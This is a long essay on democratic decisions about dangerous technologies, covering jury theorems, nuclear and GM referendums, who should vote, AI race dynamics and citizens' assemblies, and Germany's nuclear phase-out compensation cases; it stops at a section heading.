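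Voters in a small town have a stronger incentive to get the answer right, but only if they care about other residents. If each of the other residents is equally likely to vote either way, one resident's vote has about a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the referendum. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, the plant makes each resident worse off by $500 a year, so a selfish voter gains little more than a dollar a year by getting the answer right. A voter who cares about everyone in the town gains 1/400 of $50 million, or $125,000 a year, which is enough to justify spending several evenings reading the safety file. But if a clear majority has already made up its mind, the chance of casting the deciding vote is practically zero.

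Somin wants people to make fewer decisions at the ballot box and more by "voting with their feet", because someone choosing where to live has a reason to learn about the place. A resident who fears the plant could move, if she can afford to, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world. Somin's argument also applies equally to voters who would permit a technology and those who would ban it, and limiting what voters decide would leave more of these choices to the companies that profit from the technologies.

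### The jury theorem

An electorate can be wiser than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered a question with one right answer, put to an odd number *n* of voters. If each has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

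where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, P approaches 1 as the electorate grows. If *p* is below one half, P approaches 0.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large electorate is very reliable if its members are slightly better than chance and almost always wrong if they are slightly worse. Somin similarly argues that errors cancel out only if they are random, and that even a slight bias in one direction can make a mistake virtually certain.

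The theorem also requires independent voters. If all 101 copy their answer from one newspaper that is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 55 per cent of the time. Weaker dependence also lowers the majority's accuracy. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a misleading film lowers every voter's accuracy to 45 per cent, and that otherwise each voter is right 57.5 per cent of the time. The average is still 55 per cent, but the majority of 101 is right only about 78 per cent of the time. With a million voters, it would still be right only 80 per cent of the time, because a large electorate that has seen the film is almost sure to be wrong.

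Research on risk perception suggests that voters often make the same errors. Dread of nuclear power, for example, biases many people in the same direction. Cultural cognition biases two groups in opposite directions, so some of their errors cancel, but the result may then depend on which group is larger.

Experts can also share errors. If five independent engineers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 99 per cent of the time, but if they all rely on the same computer model, their majority is closer in reliability to one engineer than to five independent ones. The theorem therefore gives the town a reason to consult several teams that use different methods. It doesn't help the town decide whether $500 is worth the danger, unless that question also has a right answer.

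### Austria's unopened reactor

Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum on whether to start the plant. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 out of some 3.2 million votes. A month later, parliament prohibited nuclear power stations unless a further referendum approved one, and the plant never opened.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the vote, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactor safety. The margin was so small that those votes could have decided the result.

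Four German reactors of the same design later ran for a combined total of roughly 100 years without a major release of radiation, although a hydrogen explosion tore open a pipe at one, Brunsbüttel, in 2001. This record is reassuring, but like fifty safe years at the invented plant, it is too short to rule out a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of disaster. The Chernobyl accident convinced many Austrians that they had chosen well, but it was weak evidence about Zwentendorf because the Soviet reactor had a very different design. The voters avoided a small chance of a catastrophe, but the country instead accepted steady pollution from a power station it built at nearby Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019.

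### Switzerland's repeated moratorium

In November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters, with majorities in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. Research remained legal, and the government paid for a national programme to study the crops' risks and benefits. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no evidence that GM plants harmed health or the environment. It also expected the crops to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit under the conditions at the time.

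Parliament has nevertheless extended the moratorium five times, most recently to the end of 2030. If voters supported it because they feared for their health, the research removed much of their reason. If they wanted to keep Swiss farming distinctive, that reason still holds, and the moratorium is easier to defend because they are giving up only a small benefit. In that case parliament should defend it as a choice about farming and stop presenting it as a pause to gather evidence. Opponents can force a referendum on a federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures.

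### The Cambridge citizens' panel

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists warned that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was slight. The city council suspended the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field to study the technology before the council decided.

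The panel spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal safety guidelines, with additional precautions and a city committee to oversee them. The council made these recommendations law the next month.

The epidemics that some scientists had feared did not occur. Federal officials began to relax their guidelines within a few years, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Lay people had judged a disputed danger about as well as anyone could have at the time, though one panel in a university city is too little evidence that others would do the same. The delay also did little harm. The suspension lasted about seven months and ended once the panel reported and the council acted, whereas the Swiss moratorium outlasted the research that was supposed to inform it.

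## Whose votes and interests count

The Cambridge council answered to voters in Cambridge, although bacteria that escaped from Harvard's laboratory could have spread beyond the city. People in Boston, just across the river, had no vote. The problem is bigger between countries. Farmers in north Wales had no say over Soviet reactors, but after the Chernobyl accident, radioactive rain fell on their hill farms, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and British officials restricted the sale of sheep there until 2012.

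### A town downwind

Suppose the company offers to build its plant at another site, far enough from the town that an accident would harm nobody there. The wind at the new site blows across a national border towards another town, where 80,000 people live. Residents of the original town would still gain $500 a year each, while the people downwind would gain nothing and face a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that killed them all. The expected toll is eight deaths a year. At $10 million per death, that is a cost of $80 million a year, compared with a total benefit of $50 million.

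The original town would probably approve the plant by a huge majority, but neither Christiano's argument nor Waldron's would justify that decision to someone downwind who had no vote. Christiano's argument for equal votes works best when people have roughly equal stakes, and Waldron's reply to a losing voter was that she had been one of the people who decided.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so she would get a vote. In *Proximity Principle Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that electorates based on territory used to come close to this ideal because people mostly affected their neighbours. Globalisation has made that much less true.

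The principle has a logical difficulty, because whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters decide. If they reject the plant, it never endangers anybody downwind, so nobody can tell whether those people were entitled to vote until the vote is over. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) therefore favours including everyone the decision could possibly affect. Taken literally, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Counting only realistic possibilities, as Gardiner does for precaution, would keep the electorate manageable for a power plant, but not for a technology that could realistically kill everyone.

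Even a vote may not protect the people downwind. If everyone in both towns votes in their own interest, they approve the plant by 100,000 to 80,000, although it does more harm than good. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving more voting weight to people whom a decision affects more. Here, a resident of the original town has $500 a year at stake, and a resident downwind has $1,000, the amount the company would owe her for the risk.

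| Who votes | For the plant | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town, one vote each | 100,000 | 0 | Build |
| Both towns, one vote each | 100,000 | 80,000 | Build |
| Both towns, votes weighted by stake | 50 million | 80 million | Forbid |

Weighted votes give the better result here, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its own. Weighted votes also violate May's condition of anonymity, because the result depends on who cast which vote. Angell and Huseby consider another scheme, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions. People downwind could save their votes for the decision about the plant, and no official would have to calculate how much was at stake for them.

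Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that covers most of Europe, a government planning a nuclear power station must notify and consult neighbouring countries that the station could seriously harm, and let their residents comment. Those neighbours do not get a vote, and the government planning the station still makes the decision.

### Only those whom the law coerces

A rival principle would include fewer people. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a democratic state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. In his view, coercion always infringes a person's autonomy, even if she still has plenty of good options, because it subjects her to someone else's will. A democrat can't justify this just by showing that she ought to agree, because she must also be able to take part in the decision. Since border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens,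 Abizadeh concludes that a state may not settle its border policy without giving foreigners a say. He does not reject the all-affected principle, but his argument does not need it.

This principle gives surprising results when applied to the plant. A ban coerces the company, so the directors should have a say in it. Permission to build does not order people downwind to do anything, so even though 80,000 of them could die, they are not coerced and apparently have no claim to a vote.

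A defender of the principle could reply that the police would arrest a downwind resident who crossed the border to shut the plant down. Permission to build is therefore backed by a threat, and Abizadeh counts threats as coercion. This would get her a vote, but her complaint is about the fallout, and she would have it even if nobody guarded the plant. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle. They suggest treating the people a law coerces as one group among all those it affects, which seems right.

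*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would instead narrow the principle further, to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A foreign company that wanted to build a reactor in the town would then have little claim to vote on a ban, since it could build elsewhere.

### Permitting a danger and forbidding it

If an American company built an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 80 million, including more than 76 million people outside the United States. By permitting the system, Congress would expose people abroad to a danger they had no chance to vote against, whereas a ban would mainly deprive them of products they might have bought.

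On most views of rights, a complaint about being endangered is much stronger than a complaint about being denied a benefit. A person downwind has a claim not to be killed by her neighbours' power plant, but no similar claim to have them build one and sell her the electricity. So a national majority needs foreigners' agreement less when it bans a technology that endangers people worldwide than when it permits one.

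The difference is smaller when a restriction itself harms foreigners. A country that bans reactors and burns coal instead sends soot across its borders. A ban may also drive developers to a country with weaker rules, leaving everyone in more danger. And stopping someone who was about to help is worse than declining to help. If a government forbids a company to make a vaccine that another country has ordered, people there can fairly complain that it blocked help they were about to receive.

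Giving foreigners votes on AI would not necessarily lead to more restrictions, and might lead to fewer. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

### People who do not exist yet

People not yet born may have the most to lose from extinction. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, argues that liberals in particular should care about them. Schmidt defines freedom by the options a person can actually take. Liberals value this freedom because it is good for people and for social progress, and because respecting people means letting them set their own ends, and these reasons apply whenever a person lives.

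Schmidt calls his view "long-term liberalism". It can justify restricting people's freedom now to protect more freedom later, as when governments limit greenhouse gases. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it held that a climate law postponed too much of the reduction in emissions, which would have forced people to accept much harsher limits later. Schmidt expects that measures that are good for freedom in the long run will usually preserve it in the short run too. Someone who counts the freedom of every later generation has a strong reason to oppose a surveillance state that nobody could ever dismantle.

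His view also favours a moratorium over a ban that later voters could not repeal, because those voters might know how to use the technology safely and a moratorium leaves the choice to them.

Extinction is harder for Schmidt, because it would leave no future people to be unfree. He assumes that respect for persons gives us a reason not to create people who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who would have a lot. To count the loss of future generations against extinction, he therefore relies on a separate reason to promote freedom, including by bringing free people into existence. Many philosophers doubt this reason exists. They can still oppose extinction because of what it would do to everyone now alive.

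Even if future people's interests count, it doesn't follow that anyone should vote on their behalf. They can't choose their representative or remove one who gets their wishes wrong. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a small group of scholars applies even more strongly here, because an official who believed that people in a thousand years would want to colonise the galaxy could claim their support, and they couldn't deny it.

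The number of future people is a further problem for giving them votes. Schmidt cites an estimate of 10¹⁴, or 12,500 for every person now alive. If each had a proxy vote, whoever cast those votes would be a dictator. Giving their representative a single vote would avoid this but have almost no effect.

A spokesman with no vote may work better. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. Porter and Gibbons doubted that such an office would be enough, but a commissioner can at least make a parliament explain in public why it is leaving a danger to future generations, and voters can still ignore bad advice.

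### Patients who cannot wait

People dying of a disease that a new technology might cure may not live to see the end of even a short moratorium. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates what superintelligence would be worth to people now alive. He thinks building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. About 62 million people die each year, and he expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure most of what kills them.

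In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, people would always have the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

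The limit also depends on how long a person has left to live. With the same gain of 20 years, a patient with two years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 2/22, or 91 per cent, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 1 − 70/90, or 22 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and healthy. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it has a reason to launch sooner.

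He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. These are some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that give people now alive the longest life expectancy:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
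| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These figures overstate the harm of waiting. In the model, everyone has a constant yearly risk of death and an average of 40 years left to live, so 2.5 per cent of people die each year. That would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number.

The error matters a great deal for the 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and lose an 80 per cent chance of a far longer life. That loss is also 2 points, so there is little reason to wait. In reality only about 0.8 per cent of people die in a year, so the loss is about 0.6 points. Waiting then remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent, which takes roughly ten years instead of the model's eight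 months.

Bostrom also considers a more detailed model in which researchers make their fastest progress on safety once they have a finished system to study. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that living people care whether humanity survives them, so even a calculation limited to their interests should include that concern. Bostrom replied that governments do little for people in the distant future. He also wrote that he would not argue that this is the right moral stance overall.

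The comparison with surgery is more basically flawed because a heart patient decides about a risk to his own life, while a risky technology can endanger everyone. A dying woman may accept a 91 per cent risk to her own life, but that does not entitle her to impose it on a neighbour's child. Weighting votes by what each person has at stake would not clearly help her either, since the child could lose 70 years of life.

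Even patients who endanger only themselves have no general right to try an unproven treatment. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the U.S. Constitution does not entitle terminally ill people to experimental drugs that regulators have not approved. In 2018 Congress gave many of them a way to obtain such drugs. A majority that restricts a risky technology can similarly reduce the harm to patients by exempting medical tools that don't endanger the public and paying for other research into the same diseases.

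Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first minister of digital affairs, has proposed something similar for AI as a whole. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang proposes that developers keep accelerating tools known to be safe, such as translation software, and give them the computing power that would otherwise go into systems nobody understands. This would help patients whose cure needs only specialised AI, but not any whose cure requires superintelligence, and a majority that delays superintelligence should admit this.

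### The race as a stag hunt

If only one country restricts AI, it may lose the benefits and still face the danger. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain that such agreement does not stop companies from racing, because each worries that its competitors will carry on. The American and Chinese governments have the same worry about each other. American companies and officials then cite China as their main reason to oppose binding rules at home.

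Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he expects someone else to leave.

With invented payoffs for one company, the choice looks like this:

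| | Rivals slow down | A rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

The company should slow down if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 3/4. Suppose it has five rivals. If it thinks each is 95 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so it should slow down too. If it thinks each is only 90 per cent likely to, the chance falls to 59 per cent and it should race, although all six companies would be better off if they all slowed down.

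Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than coercion. They need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own safety limits.

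This argument depends on what the racers want. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, and expects the winner to dominate the world for generations, might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then race whatever it expected its rivals to do, and if it had proof that they had slowed down, it would only conclude that it could win. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang think does not describe the AI race. If they are wrong about even one major power, a trusted witness will not be enough without penalties for racing.

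### What a random assembly could decide

Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota had already argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) reports that organisers were setting up a global assembly that would start with climate change.

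A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 40 Americans, 170 Chinese and nearly 180 Indians. If 55 per cent of the world wanted slower AI development, a majority of the sample would almost certainly want it too. If only 51 per cent did, the sample would have a majority in favour roughly three times in four. But if the sample met as an assembly, its members would hear evidence and argue about it, and some would change their minds. They might then no longer agree with the public they resemble, and people who hadn't heard the evidence might not see why they should defer to the assembly.

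A global assembly chosen by lot would not have people's authorisation just because it resembled them. Everyone in the world would have an equal chance of serving, about 1 in 8 million, but those not chosen could neither elect the members nor remove them. Estlund's example of a coin toss is just as fair, yet nobody is obliged to obey the result. If the assembly's decisions are better informed than a parliament's, that is a reason to listen to it, but Estlund would still ask what gives it the right to rule.

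A global assembly could draw authority from existing political bodies. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's restrictions on abortion, and parliament then put an amendment to a referendum, which passed in 2018. There is no world electorate to ratify a global assembly's advice, so national parliaments would have to do so, and people in countries without free elections would have little influence over the result.

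The assembly would need much less authority to act as a witness, because it would only report whether others were keeping their promises, not give orders. Its members have no shares in an AI company and no election to win, but most could not inspect a computer system themselves, so they would need independent engineers. A member from an authoritarian country might also fear punishment at home for an unwelcome finding, which is a good reason for secret ballots.

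Who organises a public consultation also matters. In an essay quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Landemore suggests using AI companies' own models to consult the public, because no government has ever been in two-way contact with so many people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Consulting people this way would be cheap, but the company running it could influence the questions and the summary of the answers, so a rival government would have no more reason to believe the result than to believe the company's inspectors.

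A witness also has to keep watching, and an assembly that met for a few weeks could not tell whether anyone had resumed racing a year later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises scholars' attention to temporary assemblies and recommends studying lasting democratic publics instead. To serve as a witness, an assembly would have to become a permanent institution with rotating members and a funder that does not control it.

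Such an institution might be useful long before it had the power to bind governments. Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made those rulers answer to others well before most people could vote. An assembly that could demand documents from AI companies and publish its findings would be a comparable early step. If it reported that a company had broken its promise, though, the company's own government would still have to stop the company.

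## What the majority owes those it restricts: the German nuclear cases

A government that stops a company's activity may destroy the value of investments the company made lawfully, sometimes with the government's encouragement. Germany did this to its nuclear industry. Parliament promoted nuclear power from 1959, decided in 2002 to phase it out, granted the reactors extra operating years in 2010 and took those years back in 2011. The Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down acts of parliament, ruled on the permission for nuclear power in 1978, and in 2016 it ruled on the 2011 reversal. After the second ruling, the state paid the power companies €2.4 billion.

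### Kalkar and the basic choice

In December 1972 officials issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make new fuel as it runs, at Kalkar in western Germany. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to stop it. The judges who heard his appeal thought parliament should have set more definite rules for such a dangerous technology, and they referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, under which the officials had issued the permit.

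The court held that the choice for or against nuclear power affects citizens' freedom and living conditions so deeply that only the legislature may make it. Parliament had made that basic choice in the act, and it could leave the detailed safety standards to officials. The act required applicants to take every precaution necessary in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court thought the vagueness of this standard protected people, because the required precautions become stricter as knowledge grows, whereas a fixed list would soon be out of date.

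The act also allowed officials to license a reactor even when nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The tolerable probability must fall as the possible harm gets worse, much as in Feinberg's rule. The court gave no figures. If a legislature capped the expected toll at one death a year, an accident that would kill 1,000 people could have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and one that would kill 100,000 at most 1 in 100,000. The plant in the invented town, at 1 in 10,000, would exceed the cap.

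The farmer therefore had to live with a residual risk he had never accepted. McCarthy or Hansson would ask what he got in return, but the court did not. It reasoned that nobody could yet tell whether breeders would prove useful or harmful, that parliament bore the political responsibility for the choice, and that judges had no legal standard for making a better one. In exchange for this deference, the court imposed a duty of review. If unforeseen developments undermine the original decision, the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider it, and every branch of the state must try to recognise dangers in time. Kalkar was a prototype, and parliament did not expect to decide about industrial use before the 1990s. Engineers finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government refused to let it start, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

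### Twelve years granted and revoked

In 2002 parliament gave each German reactor an allowance, the amount of electricity it could still generate before it had to close. Parliament based the allowances on a working life of 32 years, which it considered long enough for owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. The law set no closing dates, and owners could transfer an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. In late 2010 a new governing coalition increased the allowances enough to run each reactor for about 12 more years.

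On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Within a week the German government announced a moratorium. By August parliament had cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every reactor. Eight had to close at once, and the last had to close by the end of 2022.

Three power companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the new law. Companies owned by the German state cannot claim constitutional rights, but the court made an exception for Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. It did so partly because EU law protects businesses based in other member states and partly because Vattenfall had no other legal remedy against the statute. A foreign owner with no part in electing parliament could therefore at least challenge the law in court.

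The companies argued that Germany had expropriated them, which would have entitled them to compensation. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court disagreed. A state expropriates an owner only when it acquires the property for itself or for someone else, and nobody had acquired the reactors. Parliament had limited how the owners could use the reactors. Such limits normally require no compensation, but they must be proportionate. The court applies this requirement more strictly when a limit deprives an owner of something specific.

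### Aim, suitability and necessity

The proportionality test has four steps. A restriction must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, and strike a fair balance between the burden on the people restricted and the benefit to the public. A law that fails any step is unconstitutional.

The phase-out passed the first step easily. Parliament wanted to end the residual risk of nuclear power as soon as possible, and the court considered this legitimate even if only parliament's willingness to accept the risk had changed. The German constitution also obliges the state to protect life and health, and to protect the natural environment, partly for the sake of future generations.

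A law is suitable if it can help achieve its aim. Closing reactors earlier shortens the time in which they can melt down. The court held that reducing the danger at home was enough, even though Germans would still live near reactors just across the border.

A law is necessary if no other measure would be equally effective and restrict the owners less. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a milder but less effective measure does not make the law unnecessary. Stricter safety rules would have cost the companies less than closure, but they would not have been as effective, because even a safer reactor has some residual risk.

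The result also depends on how the majority describes its aim. If the invented town wants to reduce its risk to 1 in 100,000 a year, a stronger containment building might make a ban unnecessary. If it wants no reactor at all, only a ban will achieve that. A majority could make any ban look necessary by writing the ban into its aim, so it should state what danger it wants to prevent, and courts should be suspicious when it doesn't. In the German case, the outcome depended mostly on the fourth step.

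### Fear without new evidence

The companies called the reversal irrational because parliament had accepted the risk for another 12 years in late 2010, then changed its mind a few months later, although the reactors were no more dangerous than before. The court agreed about these facts, and by then almost everyone accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new or greater danger at German plants.

The court still upheld the reversal. It reasoned that how much residual risk a country should accept is largely a political question, especially when an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage. Parliament may consider what the public will accept when it permits nuclear power, so it may also do so when it withdraws permission. An accident abroad can legitimately change how people judge a danger they already knew about.

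Sunstein's distinction between values and blunders supports this reasoning. Fukushima gave Germans no reason to think a reactor in Bavaria was more likely to fail, but watching the evacuation could change how much danger they would accept for cheap electricity. Parliament could act on that change. The companies had no right to have the country keep accepting residual risk, just as the farmer at Kalkar had no right to have that risk eliminated.

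However, the court held that a serious restriction of basic rights must rest on dangers that are "realistically recognisable" among the public's fears. A meltdown is such a danger because engineers know how one happens and meltdowns have happened before. The court added that the political wish to follow a change in public values will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments. It declined to give a general rule for how much weight public fear should have. Parliament prevailed here because the possible harm was extreme and closing each reactor about 12 years earlier reduced the risk considerably. A city that licensed rental scooters and banned them a month later, after one widely reported death, would have a much weaker case.

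The companies also complained that parliament had acted too fast and consulted too few sources. The court replied that the constitution contains no separate duty to investigate the facts or give reasons for a statute, as long as the statute itself is constitutional. This standard is more lenient than the one in *Pfizer*, which required a scientific assessment before a ban. It is also a poor standard for legislators to set themselves, because on Estlund's view a parliament that does not examine the evidence has less claim to obedience.

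The test also has a gap, because a ban can treat the companies it restricts fairly and still cause more deaths than it prevents. The court compared the companies' losses with the reduction in nuclear risk, but none of the companies had sued on behalf of people who would breathe more smoke if coal plants replaced the reactors.

### Which losses counted

Parliament cancelled the 2010 allowances, which covered more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, about 180 years of output from a typical reactor and almost twice what remained of the 2002 allowances. Yet the court required no general compensation. The companies had done nothing to earn the 2010 allowances, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy and climate policy, and had held them too briefly to build their business around them.

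The 2002 allowances had stronger protection. The companies had built and maintained the reactors largely at their own expense, under licences that set no end date. Parliament had given them the allowances to make up for ending that arrangement, and had told them they could rely on the new one. The court held that a legislature may not cut short a promised transition merely because its political view of the risk has changed; keeping the promise must threaten serious harm to important public interests.

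The new closing dates left Vattenfall unable to use about 46 TWh in its own reactors, or 30 per cent of its original allowance. RWE would be unable to use between 36 and 42 TWh, though this was only 5 or 6 per cent of its larger allowance. E.ON and another competitor, EnBW, had more time than they needed to use theirs. Vattenfall and RWE could offer to sell them the surplus, but as the only possible buyers, E.ON and EnBW could largely dictate the price.

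The court found no good reason for the difference. Vattenfall was disadvantaged mainly because its Krümmel reactor had to close after 27 years, while every other reactor got roughly 32. Reactors of its type had reported more incidents on average, but nobody had identified a current safety defect at Krümmel. RWE had dropped a damages claim in exchange for an allowance for its Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had closed before the phase-out began. Parliament had not left RWE enough time to use that allowance at other reactors.

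Treating the two companies fairly would have placed little burden on the public. Their combined shortfall was about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with total 2002 allowances of about 262 reactor-years. Parliament could have avoided the shortfall by closing the reactors in a different order, without moving the final date.

The court also required some remedy for money companies had spent on their reactors because of the 2010 extension. It protected only investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag, parliament's elected chamber, voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the moratorium was announced to the industry. A company that invested earlier, because of a coalition agreement or a draft bill, did so at its own risk. After the moratorium, no company could reasonably count on the extra years.

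Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to correct these faults, and the closing dates stayed in force in the meantime. It could let some reactors run longer, make sure the companies could sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms, or compensate them. Any compensation had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of their loss.

### How Germany settled with the companies

Before the judgment, the companies had demanded roughly €19 billion, according to a newspaper report cited in *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* (Wehrmann, 2016). Afterwards, the head of a Berlin energy think tank expected them to get €2 billion at most. In 2018, parliament passed a law that would pay them up to €1 billion, but they would not learn the exact amount until 2023 (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*).

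That law never took effect. Because the EU restricts state subsidies, parliament had provided that the law would take effect only once the European Commission approved the payments or stated in binding form that they needed no approval. Commission officials sent an informal letter, and the German environment ministry announced that the condition had been met. In its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the letter did not meet the condition because it was not binding. The companies' rights had therefore been violated for more than two years past the deadline.

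The law would have been inadequate anyway because it limited Vattenfall's compensation to its ownership share of whatever allowance was left over in 2022. Krümmel, which Vattenfall owned jointly with E.ON, had about 88 TWh left, so Vattenfall's half was 44. If E.ON's reactors had used 38 TWh of this allowance, 50 would have remained, and the state would have compensated Vattenfall for only 25. Vattenfall could have claimed part of the price E.ON paid for the 38 TWh, but E.ON had little reason to pay much.

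In March 2021 the government and the four companies agreed on fixed sums. These are the amounts in the compensation bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), in millions of euros:

| Company | Wasted investments | Unused 2002 allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 0 | 1,425.4 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 20.0 | 860.4 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
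| E.ON | 42.5 | 0 | 42.5 |
| All four | 142.5 | 2,285.8 | 2,428.3 |

The government could have reduced the compensation by letting some reactors run longer, but it refused because the purpose of the law was to close the reactors as early as possible. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged in June 2021.

The Bundesregierung's contract with the companies, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), valued unused allowances at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. E.ON bought 13 TWh of allowances from Vattenfall for €13.92 per megawatt-hour and would not pay more, so the state paid the difference. As the court had predicted in 2016, the buyers were able to dictate the price.

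Compensating for the cancelled 2010 allowances at €33.22 would have cost the state another €60 billion. This is a rough comparison, since the price reflected the market in 2021, but it shows how much depended on the court's view that a recent political favour deserves little protection. Germany actually paid about €29 per inhabitant.

Vattenfall had also sued Germany before an international tribunal in Washington, under a treaty that protects foreign investors in energy. *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in UNCTAD's United Nations database, records a claim of €4.7 billion. Vattenfall dropped the claim as part of the settlement, so the tribunal never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. In Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, the company's chief executive said the outcome was a conservative implementation of the court's decisions but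 was acceptable.

### What a restricting majority owes

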